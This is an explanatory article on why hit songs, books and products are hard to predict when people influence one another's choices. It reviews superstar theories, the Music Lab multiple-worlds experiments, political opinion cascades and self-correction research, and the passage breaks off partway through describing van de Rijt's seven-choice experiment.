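# Limits on predicting which ideas and products will succeed when people influence one another's choices

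## Why are hits so large and yet so hard to foresee?

A few songs, books, films and consumer products become hits, while most sell very little. Researchers in sociology, economics and computer science have spent several decades studying how well anyone can predict which ones will succeed. Much of their work starts from the observation that people look at what others are choosing before they choose for themselves. When this happens, the outcome depends partly on who came early and what they happened to pick, which no study of the product alone can reveal. How much this limits prediction depends on the market, what exactly the forecaster is trying to predict, and how much of the public's response has already come in.

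Success in recorded music is very uneven. The *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) from Luminate, which supplies the data for the Billboard charts, counts 253 million tracks and 5.1 trillion plays worldwide in 2025, or about 20,000 plays per track. Almost half of the tracks, 120.5 million, got ten plays or fewer, and 29 got more than a billion. The most played, "Die With A Smile" by Lady Gaga and Bruno Mars, got 2.858 billion, roughly 140,000 times the average.

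People whose job is to spot hits often miss them. This is hard to explain if hits are plainly better than everything else, as one might conclude from numbers like that. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, by the sociologists Salganik and Watts (2009), lists some famous misses. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. NBC, CBS and ABC all rejected *American Idol*, which became a huge success for Fox. Fox had itself passed on *Friends*. MCA Records made the opposite mistake when it spent $2.2 million producing and marketing *Ultimate High*, the first album by the singer Carly Hennessy, which sold 378 copies in three months.

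These stories are weaker evidence than they seem. People retell the one about the eight publishers because the book they rejected was Harry Potter. The many correct rejections don't get retold, and Salganik and Watts note that flops are rarely written about at all. They also give a broader estimate that major labels lose money on 90% of the artists they sign. A label can still do good business this way if one hit pays for nine failures. But the estimate does suggest that the label can't tell which artist will be the hit, since otherwise it would sign only that one.

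Markus Dohle, the head of the publisher Penguin Random House, testified in August 2022 in the US Justice Department's lawsuit to stop the company from buying its rival Simon & Schuster. "Everything is random in publishing. Success is random," he said, as Victoria Bekiempis reported in Vulture. He had a motive for saying so, because the company's defence relied on portraying publishing as a gamble, while the government wanted to portray publishers as shrewd, as Publishers Weekly noted in its report of the trial. According to a company presentation discussed in court, the top 4% of profitable titles bring in 60% of the profit, and books with higher advances tend to sell more, with exceptions. Dohle accepted the correlation but added that some big advances "flop completely". Publishers' guesses therefore do seem to have some predictive value, but it is hard to say how much, because publishers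 have good reason to promote most heavily the books they paid the most for, and that promotion may account for some of the correlation.

### Two theories of stardom

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained the size of hits without appealing to luck. His main rival is Moshe Adler, who published *Stardom and Talent* in 1985 and compared the two theories in a 2005 handbook chapter of the same title.

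Rosen began with performers who differ in talent. Before recording, even the best singer could reach only a limited number of people, so lesser singers found audiences too. Cheap copying removed that limit. A recording by the best singer costs the listener about as much as one by the second best, so everyone can buy the best, and a small difference in talent becomes a very large difference in sales.

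That explains why success is so unequal, but not why it is hard to predict. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) observed in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* that in models of this kind, quality is known and determines success exactly. If that were true, a publisher would only need to choose the best manuscript.

The theory also does not easily explain stars' incomes. Adler retells an argument by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot (1998). In a small example, two listeners would each pay at most $1 to hear artist A and at most $2 to hear the more talented artist B. Without copying, each artist serves one listener, A for $1 and B for $2. Now copying becomes free. If B tries to sell to both listeners at $1.50, A can charge $0.25, which leaves a listener $0.75 better off with A and only $0.50 better off with B. To keep both customers, B has to charge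 $1 and so earns $2 in total, the same as before. For a star to grow rich, then, something besides talent must keep audiences from switching to cheaper artists. Borghans and Groot thought that people like to watch whoever is reputed to be the best. Adler replied that a low enough price already makes up for the difference in talent, so people must value popularity itself.

In Adler's theory, enjoyment of music or painting grows with knowledge, which people acquire by listening and looking, talking with friends, and reading about the artist. Talking and reading are much easier when the artist is popular, so people gain from consuming what others consume. Suppose several artists are equally talented and listeners pick among them at random. One will end up slightly ahead by chance. Other listeners then switch to that artist because of the lead, which makes the lead bigger. An equally good newcomer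 cannot win them over by charging less, because a lower price doesn't give listeners more people to talk to about the newcomer. Artists can also try to create the early lead themselves. Adler mentions writers who buy their own books to reach the bestseller list and musicians who bribe disc jockeys.

Adler believes that many artists have star-quality talent, but he doesn't demonstrate it, and theories that give more weight to merit can also model how success develops over time. In a 1988 model by Glenn MacDonald, talent is the probability of giving a good performance. Audiences can't observe talent directly, so they rely on track records. Artists who perform badly drop out, and those who remain draw larger audiences. Newcomers are a risk in this model, but artists of equal talent do equally well, whereas in Adler's model their success can differ greatly.

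### How popularity feeds on itself

Adler's snowball is one case of social influence, in which knowing what others chose affects a person's own choice. Salganik and Watts distinguish two forms of it. First, people can use popularity as evidence. Nobody can sample everything on offer (streaming services received about 106,000 new tracks a day in 2025, according to Luminate), so a person short of time may reasonably suppose that a song many others have picked is worth hearing. Second, popularity can give people a reason to coordinate, as it does for Adler's listeners. People want to have seen the series their friends are talking about, and would want this even if they had time to sample everything.

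This sort of evidence is weaker if earlier listeners were themselves following the count, because a thousand downloads then reflect far fewer than a thousand separate judgements. The two motives are hard to tell apart in practice, but Salganik and Watts argue that the difference may not matter for explaining what happens to a whole market, because both lead people to imitate.

Imitation produces cumulative advantage, in which being popular now raises the chance of being chosen next. A simple model called a Pólya urn illustrates the effect. Take two songs that everyone likes equally, each with one download. Every newcomer downloads one of them, with a probability equal to that song's share of the downloads so far. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick either song. If they pick song A, it leads by two to one, and the next person picks it with probability two thirds. After two newcomers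 the count is 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3, each with probability one third. However many people arrive, every possible split is equally likely, so 95–5 is as likely as 50–50. If a thousand people instead chose by tossing coins, without looking at the count, each song would almost always get between 45% and 55% of the downloads.

Two identical songs can end up with very unequal sales, and nobody can predict which will sell more, because that depends on what the first few people happen to do. This is called path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the products and people involved. The same mechanism explains both why success is so unequal and why it is hard to predict, whereas Rosen explained only the inequality.

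Real songs differ, and real listeners don't pick them by lottery. Researchers disagree about whether chance leads of this kind survive when products differ. To study the question, they need a measure of quality that popularity hasn't influenced. They usually use how often people choose a product when they can't see anyone else's choices, which Salganik and Watts prefer to call "appeal". This measure reflects the taste of a particular population rather than artistic merit, so a song may score higher among teenagers than among their parents.

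### One history, and the stories people tell about it

Salganik and Watts imagine trying to persuade a devoted Harry Potter reader that the book's success was luck. The reader can easily reply that the eight publishers who rejected the book misjudged it, and that its sales prove it had what people wanted all along. The sales record can't settle this argument, because publishers would be surprised and one book would far outsell the rest whether the cause was hidden quality or luck that snowballed.

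The two explanations imply different results if history could be rerun many times from the day Harry Potter was published. The book would become a hit every time if its qualities explain its success, but only some of the time if cumulative advantage was a large part of the cause. Real markets run only once, and more detailed sales figures would still describe only that one run. Researchers therefore built artificial markets that they could run several times with the same songs.

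J.K. Rowling's career had something like a second run in 2013, when she published a crime novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, under the name Robert Galbraith. The news report *JK Rowling's unmasking boosts sales of The Cuckoo's Calling* says it sold 8,500 English-language copies in all formats in about three months, and 43 hardbacks in the last week before a newspaper identified her. The following week it sold 17,662. Watts concluded that the publishers who had rejected Harry Potter "might have been right all along" (Watts, in *J.K. Rowling: Fame by chance or true genius?*).

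That claim goes further than the evidence. The novel's text stayed the same while its sales rose four-hundredfold, so the text alone did not determine sales. But Rowling had a track record, and readers who trusted her name weren't necessarily copying anybody. The news also exposed the book to many people who could not have chosen it before because they had never come across it. And a crime novel for adults is a poor stand-in for a children's fantasy. The episode therefore doesn't show how a rerun of Harry Potter itself would have turned out.

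Most people never feel the need to ask whether a hit would succeed again if events were rerun, because they can easily find reasons for its success. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how easily such reasons can mislead. In its illustration, 17 ventures succeed, and 6 of them share a feature. A writer who picks five successes can include four that have the feature, and readers will take it for a cause, although a full count that included failures would link it with failure.

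They then tested how much selected examples sway people who know about the selection. One group of online participants saw five start-ups that had reached a billion-dollar valuation, with the names of founders who had graduated from college. A second group saw the same companies with the names of founders who had dropped out, and a third group saw no examples. The analysis kept only participants who had correctly acknowledged that the examples were one-sided. All participants then bet on either an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, with a $1 bonus if that founder had built a billion-dollar company. People who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than people who had seen graduates. Most were fairly confident in their bet, and many wrote a causal explanation of their own. Readers of music biographies may behave differently from people betting on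 companies, but accounts of why a song became a hit usually rest on the same kind of selection.

Social influence makes the illusion worse. The more people know about one another's choices, the more they seem to agree. Salganik and colleagues argue that this makes the winners' features look, in retrospect, like what the public wanted. Adler adds that listeners know famous artists' work far better than obscure artists' work, which biases any comparison of the artists' talent. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), an essay for The New York Times, Watts preferred a publisher's explanation that Lynne Truss's surprise bestseller about punctuation, *Eats, Shoots & Leaves*, "sold well because lots of people bought it."

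A fair test of foresight therefore has to specify what the forecaster knew and when. Researchers call a prediction *ex ante* if it uses only information available before anyone has responded to the product. Predicting from early sales, views or shares is called "peeking". Peeking can work well even in the toy market of two identical songs, where a forecaster who has watched the first hundred downloads has a good idea of the final split. The forecaster can do this without learning anything about the songs, because the chance events that shape the split have already happened. A publisher setting an advance or a studio approving a film has to decide before there are any early responses to use.

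The size of the unpredictable part matters beyond the record business. AI systems now choose much of what people see and hear, and a system that learns from past hits will learn the effects of chance along with the public's taste. Publishers, labels and studios use forecasts to decide what to produce, and if a bad forecast stops a book from being published, no one can find out from its sales that the forecast was wrong. Watts also extended the argument to technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, such as operating systems. If AI products spread in a similar way, it will be hard for the same reason to forecast how quickly people will adopt them and whose product they will choose.

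## What happened when the same music market was run several times?

In October 2004 Salganik and colleagues opened a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked for free. The site was really nine separate markets with the same 48 songs, and software assigned each visitor to one of them at random. The researchers truthfully told visitors that they were studying musical taste, but didn't mention the separate markets or the random assignment.

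In eight of these worlds, visitors could see how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, they saw only the names of the bands and songs, so they chose independently. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The worlds had the same songs, and their visitors were very similar because they were assigned at random, so differences in songs or visitors can't explain why a song would do well in one world and badly in another.

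The researchers ran all nine worlds twice, with 14,341 participants in total. In experiment 1 (7,149 participants), the site showed the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each participant. In experiment 2 (7,192 participants), the influence worlds listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, while the independent world listed them in a single column in random order. In both experiments, each influence world received about 700 people and the independent world about 1,400.

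### Unknown songs and mostly teenage listeners

The songs had to be new to everyone, because visitors who already knew a band would bring outside opinions of it. Salganik and colleagues randomly selected about 200 bands from those paying for a premium page on the music site PureVolume. They dropped any that had toured widely or had at least 30,000 hits on their page. Of the remaining bands, 51 agreed to take part, and the researchers used 48 because that was how many fitted on a screen. A student radio DJ and the music editor of a teen website recognised none of them. Asking visitors which bands they knew was less useful, since about 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up.

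Most participants came from Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers. Visitors clicked on a title, heard the song, rated it from one to five stars and then decided whether to download it. In experiment 1, the average visitor listened to 3.8 songs and downloaded 1.1, but the median visitor listened to one and downloaded none, so a fairly small group of keen listeners produced most of the listens and downloads.

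Friends in different worlds could have told each other about songs, so the researchers discarded the data of anyone who said a friend had recommended a particular song or band. They also discarded anything a visitor did more than two hours after registering. Each person could add only one download to a song's displayed count, which stopped bands from inflating their own numbers by clicking repeatedly. Some information may still have passed between worlds, but it would have made them more alike, so the measured differences are, if anything, too small.

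### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Both of the main measures start from a song's market share, meaning its downloads divided by all the downloads in its world. For inequality within a world, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, G, which economists also use for incomes. It adds up the gaps in market share between all pairs of songs. If there are S songs and song i has share mᵢ, then

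G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

where the double sum counts every pair twice, once in each order. G is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song takes everything.

Unpredictability, U, compares the worlds with one another. For each song, take every pair of worlds, find the gap between the song's share in one and its share in the other, and average those gaps. U is the average of the results over all songs:

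uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

U = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_S) / S

Suppose a market has three songs and two worlds:

| Song | Share in world 1 | Share in world 2 | Gap between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

In world 1, the gaps between the songs' market shares are 0.30 (A and B), 0.50 (A and C) and 0.20 (B and C). They add up to 1, or 2 when each pair is counted twice, so G = 2 / (2 × 3) = 0.33. World 2 has the same three shares in a different order, so its G is also 0.33. Between the two worlds, the songs' shares differ by 0.30, 0.30 and 0, so U = (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) / 3 = 0.20. If world 2 had been a copy of world 1, G would still be 0.33 but U would be zero.

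### Bigger hits, and different ones

Visitors paid attention to the counts. Salganik and Watts report that in the influence worlds of experiment 1, a visitor had about a 20% chance of playing whichever song was then the most popular, and about a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. In experiment 2, with the songs in chart order, the chance of playing the top song rose to almost 50%, compared with about 5% for a song in the middle of the chart.

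As a result, success was more unequal in all sixteen influence worlds than in the matching independent world. Among people choosing independently, the Gini coefficient (G) was 0.24 in experiment 1 and 0.19 in experiment 2. In the influence worlds, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in experiment 1 and from 0.45 to 0.56 in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts compare the increase between the two experiments to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria at the time.

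The hits also differed from world to world. For example, "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky, the first song in the file from *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008), got 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 downloads in the eight influence worlds of experiment 1. The average is 23, and chance alone would usually keep the count between about 14 and 33, but three of the eight counts fall outside that range. Most of the difference came from how many people played the song. In the world where it got 40 downloads, 124 people played it, compared with 48 in the world where it got 10. This fits the conclusion of *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) that the download counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it.

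Better songs, as measured by their popularity in the independent world, did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that "almost any other result is possible." Watts wrote in The New York Times that a song in the top five for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of an influence world. The chance would have been about 10% if quality had no effect and 100% if quality alone determined the ranking.

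Watts's most striking example is "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. The quality rank is somewhat uncertain because songs in the middle of the table had similar numbers of downloads, and the independent world of experiment 1 recorded only about 33 per song. A few people choosing differently could have moved a song many places. The gap between first and 40th is much harder to explain this way.

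The best songs had the least predictable market share, because they had the most to gain when things went well, while middling songs had the least predictable rank, because they could move either up or down. A record label mostly cares about market share, because its revenue depends on it, and by that measure it was much easier to predict the flops than the size of the hits.

### How much of the difference was sampling noise?

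Some of the differences between worlds would have arisen even if nobody had looked at the download counts. An influence world recorded about 830 downloads in experiment 1, or 17 per song, and about 1,010 in experiment 2, or 21 per song. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so a song that would get 17 downloads on average will often get 13 or 21. A positive U therefore isn't evidence of social influence by itself.

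The independent world received twice as many people as the others because it served as the comparison. The researchers divided its members at random into two halves of about 700, treated the halves as separate worlds and calculated U between them. They then averaged U over 1,000 such splits. Since none of these people knew what anyone else had chosen, any difference between the halves came from the random assignment of people to each half. The same procedure gave a fair baseline for G, which can also depend on the number of people.

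Salganik and colleagues published the results for U as a chart. *Of Songs and Men*, by the physicists Borghesi and Bouchaud, gives the values as about 0.0045 for the independent splits, 0.008 for the influence worlds of experiment 1 and 0.013 for those of experiment 2. In experiment 2, a song's market share typically differed by 1.3 percentage points between two influence worlds, which is more than half the average song's share of about 2.1%.

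But people with no knowledge of one another's choices still produced a gap more than half as large as the one in experiment 1 and about a third as large as the one in experiment 2. Treating U as a direct measure of how much luck snowballs therefore overestimates the effect, especially in experiment 1.

Influence made the worlds differ more than noise alone would. A random pair of influence worlds had less than a 1% chance of being closer together than a random split of the independent group in experiment 1, and less than a 0.1% chance in experiment 2. This test compared all 28 possible pairs of influence worlds in each experiment, but the pairs overlap heavily because they came from only eight worlds. The evidence that *stronger* influence makes success less predictable is weaker. U was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, but Salganik and Watts acknowledge that this difference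 narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06), which the increase in inequality easily met.

Sampling noise shrinks in larger markets. With a hundred times as many people, the baseline would fall to about a tenth of its size. It is less clear whether the part that comes from influence would shrink too. In Borghesi and Bouchaud's mathematical model, differences between worlds disappear in a very large market if people imitate one another only weakly, but persist once imitation passes a critical strength. They estimated that experiment 1 was well below that strength and experiment 2 was close to it. Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would have changed little, because both G and U had roughly levelled off before the experiments ended. However, levelling off among 700 people is weak evidence of what would happen in a market of millions.

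### Counts and screen position

Experiment 2 both made the download counts more noticeable and moved popular songs to the top of the screen. People tend to click on what is at the top of a list regardless of why it is there, so some visitors may have played the leading song without caring, or even noticing, that others had downloaded it. In that case, popular songs would still become more popular, but because of their position on the screen rather than because visitors took other people's choices as a guide.

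Visitors in experiment 2 were slightly more likely to play the songs at the very bottom of the chart than those just above them, which suggests that position mattered. This pattern did not appear in experiment 1, which had no chart. Salganik and Watts suggest that some people may have deliberately avoided the popular songs, or that the end of a list attracts clicks, as the last name on a ballot can attract votes. Participants were also 36% female in experiment 1 and 74% female in experiment 2, because the researchers had recruited from different parts of the same website. They doubted that this made much difference.

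Experiment 1 is therefore the better test of social influence. Its random grid gave no song an advantage in position, and the download counts alone raised both inequality and unpredictability, though by less than in Experiment 2. Experiment 2 is more like a real bestseller list or app store, where popular products are also the easiest to see, but its results don't separate the effect of the counts from the effect of the order.

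### Older listeners with different tastes

Teenagers may be unusually keen to follow the crowd. In spring 2005 the researchers repeated experiment 2 with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated study. Salganik and Watts published the results in 2009. These listeners were older, more often male and more international than those in experiment 2. They played 7.7 songs each on average, about twice as many, but downloaded only 17% of the songs they played, compared with 40% in experiment 2.

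They responded to the counts in much the same way. Inequality in their influence worlds was similar to that in experiment 2, and success was again less predictable with influence than without it. Unpredictability (U) seems to have been lower than among the teenagers, which Salganik and Watts suspect is because people who listen to more songs are less likely to miss the good ones. But there were only enough participants for two influence worlds, so only one pair could be compared. The repeat is therefore good evidence that the inequality doesn't depend on having a teenage audience, but weaker evidence about unpredictability.

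The hits changed with the audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, finished in the bottom half of six of the eight influence worlds in experiment 2. The older listeners ranked it fifth in one of their two worlds and sixth in the other.

Salganik and Watts then imagined an executive trying to forecast every song's market share. They added up the gaps between the forecast and actual shares, and compared this total error with the error from assuming that all 48 songs would do equally well. Knowing the independent shares for the same population would cut the error by 16% in experiment 2 and by 38% in the repeat. Knowing the shares from an influence world of the other population instead would barely change the error, which would fall by 2% when forecasting one population from the other and rise by 3% in the reverse direction.

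These figures probably make forecasting look harder than it was. The executive in this exercise uses the independent shares without adjusting them, although anyone familiar with such markets would expect influence to widen the gaps between songs, with the leading ones getting far more than their independent share. A forecaster who allowed for this should do better than 16%. Salganik and Watts call the exercise "purely suggestive" because they hadn't designed the experiments to answer this question.

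### The same design with political opinions

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) used multiple worlds to study how political parties come to disagree. American Democrats and Republicans hold opposing views on many issues that have little to do with each other. Each party's values may lead it to its positions, or a few people in each party may have happened to take a side early and everyone else followed.

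The researchers recruited 2,271 Americans, half from each party, and divided them among ten worlds. They chose 20 statements on subjects about which people had few settled opinions, such as cryptocurrencies, robot lawyers and the great books, and asked participants whether they agreed with each one. In eight of the worlds, but not the other two, participants first saw which party had so far been more likely to agree.

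Without this information, the parties did not differ on any statement by more than chance would explain. With it, the average gap between the parties' rates of agreement was 29 percentage points among people who identified strongly with their party and 21 points among the rest, compared with 10 and 8 points in the independent worlds. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another.

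Some of these reversals mean little, because a few answers decide which party is ahead when the two barely differ. But others were between clear majorities. In one world, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans rejected it, while in four other worlds the parties took the opposite sides. Early answers predicted later ones well: across statements and worlds, the gap between the parties among the first ten people had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone after them (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match). The gap in the independent worlds predicted the later gap much less well, with a correlation of 0.18, although another passage of the paper gives 0.43.

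In a second experiment, 2,310 people competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement, and then gave their own opinion. This weakened influence, although the researchers had expected it to do the opposite, because many participants predicted the reverse of the trend they had just seen and then answered accordingly. This time the independent worlds predicted the outcome better than the first ten people did, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.42. So for political opinions too, the outcome was easier to predict from people's independent opinions when they influenced one another less.

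Macy and colleagues designed their experiments to make early leads hard to reverse. Participants learned which party was ahead but not by how much, so a dissenting answer changed what the next person saw only if the parties were almost level. They chose this design partly because a reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt suggested that the Music Lab worlds had been slowly converging. They argue that the design is also realistic, since people usually know which party supports a policy without knowing the percentages. The questions also reminded participants of their party with the words "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". The results are best read as showing what influence can do when it is strong and hard to reverse.

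### Invented animals and quiz questions

In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) replaced the songs with AI-generated pictures of imaginary animals, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw, so that nobody could have seen them before. Visitors voted for an animal by "feeding" it. The researchers ran sixteen worlds, four for each combination of display format (a ranked list, or a cloud with all the animals visible at once) and information (with or without other people's votes).

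Showing the votes raised inequality (G) by 0.077, from about 0.62 in the independent lists, and raised unpredictability from about 0.016 to 0.026. Influence increased inequality in the cloud as well as in the list, which suggests that the effect doesn't require a ranked list. Position still depended partly on popularity in the cloud, though, because popular animals were usually placed near the centre, and they were also drawn larger.

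The evidence on unpredictability is weaker than it was for the songs. The researchers had planned for 1,000 participants but got 549, who cast 2,370 votes, or about 150 per world. They had announced their test of inequality in advance, but they changed how they measured unpredictability after seeing that most votes had gone to animals that visitors added during the experiment. The worlds therefore didn't contain exactly the same animals. The independent worlds also weren't entirely independent, because earlier votes helped determine which animals stayed on the page.

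In several influence worlds, participants came to favour eyeless underwater creatures, while those in the independent worlds mostly favoured animals with a head, eyes and a nose. Epstein and colleagues conclude that influence can help a group discover something unusual. This is a fair point against treating unpredictability as purely a loss, but the evidence that influence made the worlds diverge in this way depends on how the distance between them is measured. One measure gave a significant result, another fell just short of significance, and a third showed no effect.

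Influence doesn't always change the outcome. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, reanalysed an experiment in which people answered 30 two-answer quiz questions after seeing how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. Each question ran in 10 or 15 worlds of 100 people. The answer that was less popular among people deciding alone finished ahead in at least one world on 13 questions, but in none on the other 17.

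Epstein and colleagues also describe a music experiment by Antenore and others that found no effect of influence. It used only ten songs, and participants had time in the laboratory to try them all. People who can easily hear every song have little use for others' opinions about what to play first, so this result fits well with the lower unpredictability among the older Music Lab listeners, who played more songs.

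### What the artificial market left out

The experiment's 48 songs were more than most visitors wanted to hear, but far fewer than a streaming service offers. Salganik and colleagues expected that a longer list would have made success more unequal and less predictable. The failure to find an effect with ten songs is consistent with this. In a huge catalogue, most products never get tried, so a small early lead can decide whether anyone hears a song.

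Music Lab also had no radio, critics or advertising. Salganik and colleagues thought these make social influence "far stronger" in real markets than in theirs. This seems right where media coverage or advertising follows popularity, as when a radio station adds a song because it is climbing the charts. But a label that decides before release to promote one song heavily would presumably promote it in every world, which would make the outcomes more alike. Someone who knew the label's plans could then predict success better than the experiments suggest.

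The visitors were strangers who couldn't talk to one another, so they had no reason to coordinate their choices. Friends would probably influence one another more, but that wouldn't necessarily produce bigger hits. If people mainly copy those who resemble them, different groups may settle on different favourites, and the chance early leads that songs gain in each group could partly cancel out across the whole market. The researchers thought the effect could go either way.

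Other omissions probably make real markets more predictable than Music Lab. The researchers deliberately chose bands with no reputation, whereas a publisher considering a famous novelist's next book knows how the last one sold. Salganik and colleagues also expected that success would have been less predictable if the songs had been closer in quality, which implies that a market with a wider range of quality should be easier to forecast. Finally, visitors made their choices in a single session, and the experiment lasted less than three months. In real markets people can return to a song, tire of it or discover an overlooked one years later, which gives quality more time to affect success but also gives an early hit more time to spread.

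## Does an early lead last?

Each Music Lab world closed after about 700 visitors, too early to show whether the better songs would eventually have caught up in every world. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a larger experiment on this question, with 12,207 participants. The researchers gave the worse songs a very large head start to see whether visitors would undo it.

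The site again listed 48 songs in order of downloads. After a start-up period with true counts, the researchers inverted the chart in two worlds and left it unchanged in a third. They gave the most popular song the count and position of the least popular, the second most popular those of the 47th, and so on. The leading song had 128 downloads, but new visitors to the inverted worlds saw it at the bottom of the list with 9.

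The inverted charts only partly returned to their original order. Their rank correlation with the original chart rose from −1 at the swap to about 0 by the end, whereas a full recovery would have brought it close to 1. Salganik and Watts projected that the best song would eventually recover but the second-best would not. The correlation between popularity and quality was 0.40 in one inverted world and 0.45 in the other, compared with 0.82 in the unchanged world.

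The false charts also reduced total downloads. Visitors downloaded 2,197 and 2,160 songs in the two inverted worlds, about a quarter fewer than the 2,898 in the unchanged world, probably because the charts led people to weaker songs and they found fewer they wanted to keep.

If the second-best song would never have recovered, that is lock-in, in which an early lead sustains itself indefinitely, even for a lower-quality product. The alternative is self-correction, in which a lead not backed by quality shrinks as more people choose. It is hard to distinguish a slow recovery from a permanent setback if the experiment stops halfway.

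### The case for self-correction

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argued that leads of this kind usually correct themselves. He accepts that people follow the crowd. His point is that they have to follow it very closely to keep a mistake going. Suppose people choose one at a time between A and a better option B, and most of the early ones happened to pick A. For A to hold its share, the next person must be at least as likely to choose A as earlier people were:

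chance that the next person chooses A ≥ A's share of the choices so far

In his example, 15% of people would choose A if they couldn't see anyone else's choice, but by chance 95% of the first group choose it. The next group is influenced by both its own taste and the crowd, and 55% choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. Social influence nearly quadruples A's natural support, but 55% is less than 95%, so A's overall share falls to 75% if the two groups are the same size. The third group sees this smaller majority, fewer than half of its members choose A, and B eventually takes the lead.

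Van de Rijt then applied this test to six earlier experiments in which researchers had made an inferior or equally good option look popular. In the oldest, by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people judged the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. In another, by Goeree and others, each person privately drew a ball from one of two urns and guessed which urn it came from, after seeing everybody's earlier guesses. Economic theory predicts that rational people will ignore their own ball once enough others agree, so a wrong guess can spread for ever, but the participants trusted their own ball too much for this to happen.

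| What people did | Favoured option's share at the start | Its share of the next choices |
|---|---|---|
| Judged line lengths | 100% | 37% |
| Judged line lengths after one correct answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessed the urn, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Guessed the urn, smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Signed petitions | 99% | 52% |
| Funded projects, four early donations against none | 100% | 89% |
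| Funded projects, four early donations against one | 80% | 66% |
| Rated two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Rated a wine tainted with vinegar against an untainted one | 88% | 17% |

The next share is below the starting share in every row. The drop means less where the share started at 100%, because a single dissenter is enough to lower it. Those rows don't show whether A would have fallen below half or settled at, say, 70%. The rows that start lower are more informative, particularly the urn guesses, where a wrong majority of 64% led only 57% of people to repeat the mistake.

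The sixth experiment was the upside-down chart, where the swap favoured the lower-quality song in 20 of 24 pairs. Van de Rijt found that the better song gained ground in all 20 pairs, in both worlds, and he disputes the idea that some of them were stuck. His evidence that the better songs fully recovered is weaker. In the pair with the largest swap, the second half of visitors downloaded the better song 99 times and the worse one 58 times in one world, but 75 and 74 times in the other.

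### Were the original worlds converging?

Van de Rijt also returned to the original Music Lab data, in which every count was true. He divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the ranking in each half matched the songs' quality. For comparison, he drew samples of similar size from the independent world. These indicate how good the match could be if people followed only their own taste, given how few downloads there were. His figures, averaged over the eight influence worlds, are as follows:

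| Correlation with quality | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, influence worlds | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Experiment 1, independent samples | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2, influence worlds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Experiment 2, independent samples | 0.83 | 0.75 |

He concludes that self-correction "was already close to completion". This is right for experiment 1, where people saw the counts in a random grid and later visitors chose songs almost as if nobody had influenced them. In experiment 2, which listed the songs in order of popularity, about a third of the original gap remained. In one world, the match with quality fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.46, because a song that did poorly elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in every other world. Leaving that world out raises the later average only to 0.69. His conclusion therefore has weaker support from experiment 2, which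 is more like a real chart.

Van de Rijt suggests that the rankings began badly because the first visitors had no guidance. They tried only a few of the 48 unknown songs, and many missed the best ones. Later visitors could start from what earlier ones had liked. If so, the counts at first led people to songs that early visitors had happened to choose, and later helped people find good ones.

Van de Rijt doesn't dispute the result of Salganik and colleagues, but he measures the order of the songs, while they measured unpredictability by market share. Influence can leave the best song in first place in every world and still give it 6% of the market in one and 12% in another. A record label that knew only the ranking would know which song to promote, but not how much to spend on it.

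### Seven choices with a false start

The earlier experiments were too short to show whether an early lead lasts, so van de Rijt designed one that would run long enough. He recruited 5,068 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them make seven choices, each between two options. Some choices were matters of taste, such as wallpaper, modern art and music. In others, people solved a visual puzzle, picked the better environmental idea or chose between film stars imagined as candidates for president. He selected pairs that people found hard to decide between, so that social influence would have the best chance of affecting their choices.

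Among the 529 people who saw no counts, 31% to 41% chose A, the less popular option. Another 3,457 people saw counts that van de Rijt had rigged to start with 100 to 138 choices for A and 7 to 9 for B, giving A about 93% of the total. The counts then grew with people's real choices.

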